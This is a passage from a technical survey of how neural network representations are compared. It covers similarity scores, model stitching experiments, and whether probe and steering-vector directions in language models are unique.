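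Neighbour scores also depend on the number of inputs. With $k$ fixed at 10, Shi and colleagues increased an evaluation set from 256 to 16,384 images, and the median neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Relative to chance, the overlap rose from a little over twice the expected level to about 14 times. A larger set contains closer neighbours, so the same $k$ tests agreement at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), had taken a similar fall as a sign that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale. In their data, the overlap stayed nearly constant when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

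Stretching the distances between a model's representations can lower its CKA with another model, even if the order of all distances, and therefore every neighbourhood, stays the same. Shi and colleagues tested whether this explains the discrepancy between vision and language models by fitting an arbitrary increasing function from one model's squared distances to the other's. The function explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did, so the models differ in more than the scale of their distances.

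### Does any score win throughout?

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 scores on groups of image, language and graph networks with known differences. Two of its six tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or predictions between models trained from different seeds. Three more check whether it separates models trained in different ways, for example with partly random labels or with a shortcut that reveals the answer. The last checks whether neighbouring layers come out more similar than distant ones.

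No score was best for all three types of network. Averaged over the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. A measure of shared neighbours did best on vision models. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while SVCCA did not stand out.

The averages hide large differences between tests. On a ResNet-18 image classifier, CKA perfectly separated models that relied on different shortcuts, scoring 1.00, but it scored only 0.38 on the same test with the language model BERT. A simple variant of Procrustes alignment detected random training labels in BERT almost perfectly (0.99), while CKA scored only 0.59. Even rescaling both matrices to the same norm before computing Procrustes distance changed which differences it detected.

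Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a score based on the difference one wants to detect. Their rankings are a limited guide for interpretability research, because all the between-model tests use the last hidden layer and none measures whether a particular feature in one model has a counterpart in another.

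## What does it show when one network can run on another's activations?

Similarity scores compare two sets of activations but don't account for what the later layers do with them. In the running example, Network B outputs either $a$ or $b$ depending on the weights of its next layer, and no score based on its activations can distinguish the two cases. Stitching takes the later layers into account by feeding one network's activations through a small trained map into the rest of another network and measuring how well the combination performs.

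### Joining two trained networks

Start with two trained networks and freeze the weights of both. Take the sender's layers up to depth $\ell$ and the receiver's layers after that depth, and put a simple map $s$ between them. If $A$ is the sender and $B$ the receiver, the stitched network computes

$$F(x)=B_{>\ell}\bigl(s(A_{\le\ell}(x))\bigr).$$

We train only the map. We then test the stitched network on new inputs and compare it with the original receiver. If the receiver classifies 93% of images correctly and the stitched network 91%, the stitching penalty is 2 percentage points.

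Some map is necessary, because even two copies of one network would be incompatible if their units were ordered differently. But the map must be simple, or it could learn the task itself. For image classifiers, researchers usually choose a 1×1 convolution. These networks hold a value for each channel (the equivalent of a unit) at every position in the image. The 1×1 convolution applies the same linear map to the channels at each position, so it can't move information between positions.

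Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, another image classifier. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to test whether successful networks learn similar representations. Stitching together image classifiers trained from different seeds lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the early layers of networks trained without labels could replace those of a network trained with labels, with accuracy falling by up to 5 points. Untrained senders did much worse, especially at deeper layers, so the maps were not simply learning the task.

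A sender can also improve the receiver. When Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the stitched network was more accurate than the original receiver. They took this as evidence that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

### What the test adds to a similarity score

Bansal and colleagues argue that scores such as CKA count differences that don't affect the network's output. If we added 1,000 units of random noise to Network A, each with the same variance as its two original units, the CKA between the old and new versions would be only about 0.04 on a large sample. A stitch could discard the noise with no loss in performance. Such differences may explain one of their comparisons between a network trained with labels and one trained without, in which CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers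 but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

The penalty is also easier to interpret than CKA. A penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's early layers lowers accuracy by 3 points, whereas a CKA of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Because CKA is symmetric, it can show that two representations differ but not that one is more useful than the other.

Stitching is more useful than comparing representation matrices for studying causal role, because it changes what the later layers receive and lets us observe the effect on the output. But the result depends on the task, the data, the allowed maps and how we train the map.

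### Which maps to allow

The class of maps we allow determines which differences between networks don't affect the test's result. With only permutations, the order of the units doesn't matter, and with any orthogonal map, rotations don't matter either. For the running example, the table shows the share of the variance in the receiver's activations that the best map of each kind explains. Network B holds a rotated copy of Network A's activations, and Network C's units hold $(a,a+b)$.

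| Allowed map | A into B | A into C |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Permutation with positive scaling | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 0.82 |
| Affine (any linear map plus a shift) | 1 | 1 |

Godfrey and colleagues used stitching to study how much of the difference between networks trained from different seeds comes from the symmetries of ReLU networks. If two networks differ only by these symmetries, a permutation with positive scaling can stitch them without loss. They trained many copies of a five-layer image classifier, each about 91% accurate, and stitched 32 random pairs at their ReLU layers.

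Unrestricted linear maps nearly restored the original accuracy. Permutations with scaling lost less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer, a small loss for such a restricted class. In a layer with 256 channels, the scales have 256 free parameters, rank-1 linear maps have 511, and unrestricted linear maps have 65,536. The low-rank maps lost significantly more accuracy than permutations with scaling, even though they have more free parameters than the scales.

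The true penalty may be smaller still, because finding the best permutation is hard and the method Godfrey and colleagues used can miss it. They trained a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, then rounded it to the nearest permutation.

The result also depends on the architecture. Penalties were higher in ResNet-20, a narrower network, and inside its residual blocks permutations with scaling did worse than even rank-1 maps. Penalties were also large for vision transformers, which were stitched at the end of each block. Godfrey and colleagues expected this, since no activation function acts on the individual units there. A large penalty in such a layer may mean only that the networks differ by a rotation.

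Even when the map is restricted, a low penalty does not prove that individual units match. Suppose that Network B's next layer computes $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ from B's two units $(u,v)$, which equals $a$, and that only the sign of the output matters. If we double A's first unit, leave its second unchanged, and feed both into that layer, it computes $(2a-b)/\sqrt2$. This has the same sign as $a$ for all four inputs, so the stitch is perfectly accurate, although no unit of A has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit of B.

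### Fitting the task or fitting the activations

That stitch succeeds because we judged it by the output and not by how closely it reproduced B's activations. Researchers can train the map for either goal. Task-loss matching trains it to make the stitched network perform well. Direct matching ignores the output and looks for the map that minimises

$$\sum_x\bigl\lVert s(A_{\le\ell}(x))-B_{\le\ell}(x)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

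For linear maps this is ordinary least-squares regression, and for orthogonal maps it is Procrustes alignment.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared the two methods on three types of image classifier. Task-loss matching almost always worked. Its worst result, just after the first layer of ResNet-20, was 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at several others. At later layers, a rotation fitted by direct matching did as well as an unrestricted linear map.

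Direct matching can fail because it doesn't take into account which errors the receiver is sensitive to. It may reproduce most of the variance but distort a small component that the later layers need. Task-loss matching has the opposite weakness, since it leaves everything that doesn't affect the output unconstrained. In the example above, B's output depends only on $u-v$, so the map

$$(a,b)\mapsto(\sqrt2\,a+100b,\ 100b)$$

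gives exactly the right output. It also produces activations of around 100, while B's own never exceed 1.41.

Stitching layers at different depths provided evidence that something similar happens in real networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They found that each of the sender's layers worked well in every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected each layer to be compatible with at most a few layers at a similar depth. Stitches from an early layer to a much later one did not work well.

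Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. A late layer may still contain all the information the receiver needs, especially if the receiver needs only the class of the image. Or the map may produce unnatural activations that happen to cause the right answer. They tested the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. Maps trained on the task usually produced more distant activations than maps trained to match the receiver's, but the difference was less consistent than the researchers had expected, and they considered the test inconclusive.

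Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence that stitching can produce unnatural activations. For each layer of ResNet-18 and of a small vision transformer, they trained a detector to distinguish the network's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images, then applied it to stitched networks. With task-loss matching, the detector could often separate stitched from normal activations almost perfectly, even though the stitched network was accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training from the identity map. With direct matching, the activations looked normal whenever the stitched network performed well.

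They also checked whether each method could identify corresponding layers. Within one network, a layer should be most similar to itself, and between two seeds it should be most similar to the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often this was the case:

| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, two seeds | Transformer, same network | Transformer, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
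| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching failed partly because most of its stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the original, so tiny differences could decide which layer ranked first. But a test that gives almost every pair of layers a high score is still of little use for telling which ones are similar.

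Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which also tracked differences in probe accuracy well. The table supports this recommendation for ResNet-18. For transformers trained from different seeds, direct matching judged by accuracy was barely better than guessing, and no method did well. All their experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how language models would behave.

### Networks that use different cues

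Stitching can also succeed when two networks rely on different information. Suppose every question in our data is polite and every statement is impolite, so $a=b$ for every input. A sender that stores only politeness can then replace the early layers of a receiver that detects questions, and the stitched network makes no errors.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) created this situation using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so colour couldn't help it. They trained another to recognise the background colour behind randomly chosen digits. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network using images in which each digit was always paired with the same background colour. At every layer they tested, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network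 on its own.

The colour network might have retained some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured squares, so it had no shape information to pass on, and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the map only on coloured squares. The stitched network still sorted the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits.

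They then replaced the sender with many noisy copies of random vectors, one vector for each class. When they fed these into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was below 5% if the vectors entered before either of the first two residual blocks, about 97% if they entered before the third, and 100% after that. The ResNet-50 is only 76% accurate on real photographs. A network trained on photographs could also replace all but the last layer of one trained on recordings of birdsong. The combined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, while the original birdsong network identified only 78% of birds correctly.

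Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. An affine map can send $K$ cluster centres to any $K$ chosen points, provided no centre is a weighted sum of the others with weights, possibly negative, that add up to 1. The centres can meet this condition in a space with at least $K-1$ dimensions. With ten classes and the 512 units of ResNet-18's last layer, the map can therefore send any sender cluster to any receiver class. In line with this explanation, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it called every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2, and so on. Accuracy fell when they made the random clusters overlap by adding more noise.

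The usual control, an untrained sender, shows that the map can't create well-separated classes from poor activations. It doesn't rule out that the map succeeds by relabeling classes that a trained sender has already separated.

Several of these experiments depart from normal practice by training the map on a task that the receiver never learned. Smith and colleagues say they did this to prevent the sender from passing on relevant information. Their first experiment followed the usual procedure more closely, and it is enough to show that a low penalty doesn't imply that two networks use the same cues. A high penalty is also hard to interpret, because a good map may exist that training failed to find. This qualifies Balogh and Jelasity's view that task-loss matching can still provide evidence of dissimilarity.

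### Testing inputs that the sender confuses

The politeness example suggests a remedy, which is to add polite statements to the stitching data. A sender that stores only politeness gives the same activations for a polite question and a polite statement, while the receiver gives different outputs for the two. No map can reproduce both outputs from one activation vector. Ordinary stitching does not reveal this mismatch because the data contain no polite statements.

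Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate the missing inputs. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations nearly match those for the original image. They then train the map on the generated images, using the receiver's responses to those images as the target, and test it on ordinary images. The map should work on ordinary images if the receiver also responds in the same way to the original and generated images. Otherwise, the map learns the wrong outputs.

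They tested this by stitching four ResNet-18 senders into the same receiver, trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, one with most of its layers trained without labels, and one trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. For the last sender, they added the pixels to the images used for stitching, so each network could use its own cues. They measured how closely the stitched network's predicted probabilities agreed with the receiver's, averaging over three runs.

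With ordinary stitching, agreement was high at deep layers for all four senders. With the generated images, agreement for the sender that relied on pixels quickly fell to chance, and the decline became steeper from the first sender to the fourth. The map could still learn from the generated images. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained it on the original images' labels instead of the receiver's responses, it worked about as well as in ordinary stitching.

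A second experiment added telltale pixels that neither network had seen during training. Ordinary stitches learned to use these pixels regardless of the map's training objective. Invariance-aware stitches used them much less, and often hardly at all.

The new test ranks the senders sensibly, but its absolute values are harder to interpret. Even two networks trained on the same images with different random seeds lost some agreement. The generated images start as noise, and networks may disagree about such images even if they use the same cues on ordinary ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for functional similarity, and they tested only image classifiers.

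### Both directions, for a stated task

Stitching can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose Network D stores only $a$, and the task is to identify which of the four inputs in the running example is present. Network A can do this perfectly, but D can be right only half the time. Stitching A into D leaves accuracy at D's original 50%, so there is no penalty, but stitching D into A lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

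*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines functional similarity to require success in both directions. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the two representations, $Y$ the correct answer, and $I(Z';Y\mid Z)$ the information that $Z'$ adds about $Y$ once we know $Z$. The representations are functionally similar for the task if this quantity and its reverse, $I(Z;Y\mid Z')$, are both zero. The paper proves that this holds exactly when each representation can replace the other without loss, provided that the later layers make the best possible predictions and the map between representations can be as complicated as necessary.

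The maps used in practice are simple, so the relevant quantity is the information they can make usable. Almudévar and Ortega divide each stitched network's accuracy by its receiver's original accuracy and report the smaller of the two ratios. For A and D, the ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5.

They applied this to 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. The difference between the two directions was often close to zero, but large for many pairs. They attribute the large differences to information that later layers discard, which no map can restore. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hernandez and colleagues found that late activations worked well in early layers, while early activations failed in late layers. The early layers probably had the information, but a simple map could not perform the computation of the layers it skipped.

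The task matters as much as the direction. If the task is only to report $a$, A and D can replace each other perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it, given suitable maps. In their tests on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, the same activations were almost always at least as similar for the groups as for the classes.

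Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task. If two representations contain the same information about the input, they are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. Representations can also be functionally similar on a task without containing the same information, and many pairs of layers had high functional similarity even though neither could reproduce the other's activations well. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, to bound the error after stitching.

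Testing both directions still does not show whether two networks use different cues. Smith and colleagues also stitched their digit network into the colour network, and at some layers the stitched network was again more accurate than the receiver. This is consistent with the definition, because colour and shape carry the same information about the label when they always occur together. Telling the networks apart would require changing the data or the task so that the two cues disagree.

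Success in both directions therefore shows that each network's activations contain information that the other's later layers can use, for the chosen task and data and through the allowed maps. It doesn't establish a one-to-one match between their individual features. A rotation converts network A's activations exactly into network B's, so the networks can replace each other without loss on every task, but only A has a unit for $a$.

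## Is the direction found by a probe or a steering vector unique?

Stitching compares whole layers, but researchers interested in one property, such as whether a statement is true, usually look for a single direction. They use a probe to detect the property or a steering vector to change it. Before comparing such directions between networks, we need to know how precisely the data and the method determine them within one network.

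### Sign and scale

The labels determine the sign of a supervised probe. If a researcher labels true statements 1 and false ones 0, a higher score means "true", and swapping the labels reverses the probe's direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) similarly orders the two values of each concept, so the direction from male to female is the opposite of the direction from female to male.

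Unsupervised methods have no such order. The data vary equally along a principal component $u$ and along $-u$, so software returns one or the other arbitrarily. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, has the same problem. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and the only requirements are that the two probabilities add up to 1 and that the probe is confident. A probe that gives each statement the probability $p$ and one that gives it $1-p$ meet these requirements equally well. So even if such a method finds directions with a cosine of −0.9 in two aligned networks, the networks may represent the property in almost the same way.

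Several conventions can fix the sign, but each has limits:

- Making the largest coordinate positive works for repeated runs on one model. It fails between networks, because a rotation can change which coordinate is largest.
- A few labelled examples can show which end of the direction is positive, unless the two classes have nearly the same average score or the labels mean different things in the two datasets.
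- Choosing the sign that makes two networks' scores correlate positively on shared inputs guarantees a positive correlation, so only its size is evidence.
- Ignoring the sign hides the difference between a property and its opposite. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this for patterns in brain recordings, because arbitrary factors such as the class labels can affect their signs.

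The length of a steering vector is also arbitrary. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activations, so doubling $v$ and halving the strength $\alpha$ changes nothing. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that this makes strengths hard to compare across methods. Contrastive activation addition rescales its vectors to be comparable across behaviours but not across layers, while activation addition leaves them at their original length, so the same coefficient moves the activations by different distances.

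### Directions that the data never use

Suppose the activations in a dataset don't vary along some direction $n$, so that $n^\top h=c$ for every input. Adding $n$ to a probe $w$ gives

$$(w+n)^\top h=w^\top h+c.$$

Every score rises by the same constant, which the probe's bias can cancel, so no prediction changes.

With few examples, many probe directions fit the data equally well. In a layer of 4,096 units, the activations from 600 texts can vary in at most 599 dimensions. A probe $w$ can therefore change in at least 3,497 dimensions without changing its predictions on those texts, as long as its bias is adjusted to match. If $n$ lies in these dimensions, is perpendicular to $w$ and is ten times as long, the probes $w+n$ and $w-n$ make identical predictions on all 600 texts but have a cosine similarity of −0.98. They may disagree on new texts whose activations vary along $n$.

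Training usually avoids this by penalising large weights, which selects the probe with no component along the unused directions. The probe is then unique, but partly because of the penalty. Yao and colleagues note that the penalty measures length in the current coordinates, so rescaling some of the units can change which probe is selected.

A steering vector can change along directions that later layers ignore without changing its effect on the output. These differ from the directions along which a probe can change without changing its predictions. Suppose Network A had a third unit that was zero for every input but had a large outgoing weight. Giving that unit a weight in a probe would change no prediction, but pushing it with a steering vector would change the output. If instead the unit varied widely and the next layer ignored it, pushing it would not change the output, but giving it a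 weight in the probe would change the probe's scores.

### Reading a property and moving it

Even with unlimited data, the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which changing the property moves the activations. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with brain recordings. One channel records a signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, $x_1=s+d$, and a second records only the distractor, $x_2=d$. The signal is best read with $x_1-x_2$, whose weights are $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second channel removes the distractor. But a change in the signal affects only the first channel, so it moves the data along $(1,0)$.

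They also give an example with two classes of data, centred at $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$. Within each class, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The classes differ by $\Delta=(3,0)$, entirely in the first channel. The best linear classifier for such data uses the weights

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\propto(1,2),$$

so it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. That channel hardly correlates with the class on its own (0.04), but adding it raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92 because it cancels noise in the first.

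Steering along this probe would be a poor way to change the class. Adding $(3,0)$ moves the average of one class onto that of the other and raises the probe's score by 3. Adding $(0.6,1.2)$, which points along the probe, raises the score by the same amount, but it moves the first channel only a fifth as far and shifts the second, which the class does not affect, by about three standard deviations.

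Haufe and colleagues prove a formula that turns a reading direction into the corresponding pattern of activation. For a single probe it is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top\Sigma_x w},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data, including the difference between the classes. Here it gives $a=(1,0)$, as it should.

The formula can't separate properties that occur together. Suppose that 80% of the questions in our running example are polite and 80% of the statements are impolite. In Network A, the first unit still distinguishes questions from statements perfectly, so the probe isolates that property. But the averages for questions and statements differ by $(2,1.2)$, and adding this vector to a statement's activations would make the statement more polite as well as turn it into a question.

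Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how far the two roles diverge in three instruction-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used the family of directions

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A large $\lambda$ gives the difference in averages, and a smaller one adjusts more for the covariance, as the classifier above does. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

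For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the models. Directions closer to the difference in averages steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of model, property and layer. The exact optimum was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

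### Are steering vectors non-identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector can't be unique, because infinitely many others have the same effect. Let $o(h)$ be the model's output scores (logits) when a layer has activations $h$. For a small push,

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv,$$

where the Jacobian $J$ records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of $h$. If $Jv_0=0$, then $J(v+v_0)=Jv$, so adding $v_0$ to the steering vector changes nothing to first order. These vectors form the null space of $J$, which has $d-r$ dimensions if the layer has $d$ units and $J$ has rank $r$. Testing more prompts doesn't help if the same directions are null for all of them.

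The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires a null space that all prompts share. A language model has many more output tokens than units in a layer, so $J$ could have full rank and no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer a large null space from the activations for 200 prompts. They count the directions with a variance above 0.01 and find about 60 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

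This count finds directions in which the data barely vary, which leave a probe undetermined. It doesn't find directions that have no effect on later layers, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that these are the same directions. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 directions in any model. The cut-off is also high for Llama. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per coordinate at a nearby layer of the same model, so a direction with ordinary variance could fall below the cut-off.

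Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim through the models' behaviour, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of prompts that contrasted high and low levels of it and took the average difference in activations at the middle layer as the steering vector $v$. They then added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to $v$, and had classifiers score the text that each version produced for 100 new prompts.

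They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the mean $d$ was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They concluded that the original and altered vectors are behaviourally equivalent.

It is unclear whether the perturbation was large enough, because the paper does not give the length of $v$. The random vectors had length 1, while $v$ kept its original length. If that length was 10, the altered vector had a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so the test compared two nearly identical vectors. If it was 1, the cosine was 0.71 and the test was much stronger. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by scaling its random control vectors to the length of the steering intervention.

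An appendix does use perpendicular vectors of the same length as $v$, and its results count against equivalence. Steering Qwen towards truthfulness moved its logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did. A vector in the null space would barely have moved them. Some of this movement could be a uniform shift of all the logits, which doesn't affect the output probabilities, but the paper doesn't measure that shift separately.

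Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret these numbers differently, because the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector did. But replacing $v$ removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, replacing $v$ changes the logits $\sqrt2$ times as much as adding a vector does, which gives a ratio of 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. For Llama they were between 0.47 and 0.68, as we would expect if $v$ moved the logits further than a random vector did.

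A small difference in classifier scores doesn't by itself show equivalence. With 100 independent texts in each condition and no true difference, chance alone would give Cohen's $d$ an average size of about 0.11. The short perturbations therefore had no clear effect on the traits. But a single comparison of this kind has a margin of error of about 0.28, so it can't rule out a difference above the 0.2 threshold. A test of equivalence would need the whole confidence interval to lie within the threshold. We would also need to know how much $v$ changes the scores compared with no steering. If that effect were only 0.2, a difference of 0.12 would be more than half of it.

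Some other results exceed the threshold. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random directions per trait, the average Cohen's $d$ was 0.27 for sentiment in Llama, 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen and 0.24 for politeness in Llama. In a separate test, truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used to extract the vector. They attribute the higher values to the greater variance of the classifiers for these traits. But Cohen's $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so more variable scores should make it smaller.

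Random directions are also a weak test of whether perpendicular directions matter. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it will usually overlap very little with the few directions that affect a trait. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the concept's axis can influence whether steering works.

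**Were the vectors from different methods really opposed?** Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and Cohen's $d$ stayed below 0.27. They describe the pair with a cosine of −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, as nearly opposite in direction but equivalent in effect.

The paper describes no step that fixes the sign of the principal component. Without one, the cosine similarity of −0.54 (123 degrees) could just as well have been 0.54 (57 degrees). Under the paper's linear approximation, reversing a vector reverses its effect. So if the two vectors did push in nearly opposite directions and the texts still got similar sentiment scores, the simplest explanation would be that neither vector affected sentiment much.

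The cosines show that the two methods find different directions, as expected. A principal component depends on which directions have the most variance, so rescaling one unit can produce a completely different component, whereas a difference in averages changes only in that unit's coordinate. The behavioural experiments show that small random additions to a steering vector rarely have a clear effect on a trait classifier's average score, but not that large, distinct sets of vectors are interchangeable.

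### Comparing directions from two models

Suppose we have a probe for the same property in each of two language models with equally wide layers. As an earlier section showed, we can often rotate a model's residual stream without changing its function, and the probe rotates with it. We could therefore rotate the second model so that its probe points in the same direction as the first model's, in the opposite direction, or at any angle in between. The raw cosine between the two probes can take any value from −1 to 1 without a change in either model's behaviour.

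In the running example, the probes for $a$ are $(1,0)$ in Network A and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in Network B, with a cosine of 0.71. If we renumber B's two units, the cosine becomes −0.71. If two models have 4,096 units each and unrelated coordinate systems, the cosine will usually be within 0.03 of zero, even if both models represent the property in the same way. If the layers have different widths, the cosine isn't defined. Fine-tuned copies of one model are an exception, since they start from the same coordinates.

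A meaningful comparison needs a map between the two spaces. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language models' responses to steering approximately match after a rotation. The fit, which is 1 for an exact rotation, was 0.77 in late layers, compared with 0.40 after shuffling the word pairs. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between their three models. Probes moved through these maps kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while steering vectors usually lost more of their effect.

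Equal probe accuracy shows at most that the same labels are decodable from both models, so it can't replace such a map. Two probes with 90% accuracy can make their mistakes on different inputs and so disagree on 20% of all inputs. They may also rely on different cues, as in the stitching experiments.

The probe's accuracy may also come more from the probe itself than from the model. Karasan cites control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, as a response to this problem. In a typical control task, researchers give each word a random label, use the same label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. A large gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is therefore better evidence about the model than high accuracy alone.

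However, control tasks don't make the probe's direction unique. For linear probes trained without a penalty, the gap is the same in Networks A and C, even though the angle between the probes for $a$ and $b$ is different in each network.

### The causal inner product

Comparing angles requires an inner product. Yao and colleagues prove that converting probes into steering vectors also requires one if the conversion is to work in all linear coordinate systems. The usual choice is the ordinary dot product, but training gives no reason to prefer it at the last layer, because the output probabilities determine that layer's representations at best up to an invertible linear map.

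Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, which makes the directions for every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female.

Finding it directly would require the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about its gender. If $\gamma$ is the output vector of a random word, this leads to

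$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v.$$

Making separable concepts perpendicular still leaves $d$ free parameters in the formula. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for setting these parameters, and they choose the simplest option.

This inner product has a useful property for comparing models. If we replace every output vector $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$, the covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and

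$$(Au)^\top\left(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\right)^{-1}(Av)=u^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v.$$

The angle between two concept directions therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates. We could compare the angle between "French" and "female" in one model with the same angle in another without aligning the models. We would still need a map between the models to compare one model's direction for "French" with the other's.

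The inner product also converts reading directions into steering directions. The average difference $\bar\gamma$ between the output vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" can be used to read gender from the final hidden vector. Adding $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$ to that hidden vector should change gender without changing separable concepts. Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For the text "Long live the", adding the gender steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word in place of "king". Across similar prompts, it raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the score of "King" relative to "king". Most pairs of the 27 concepts they studied were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, formed visible groups.

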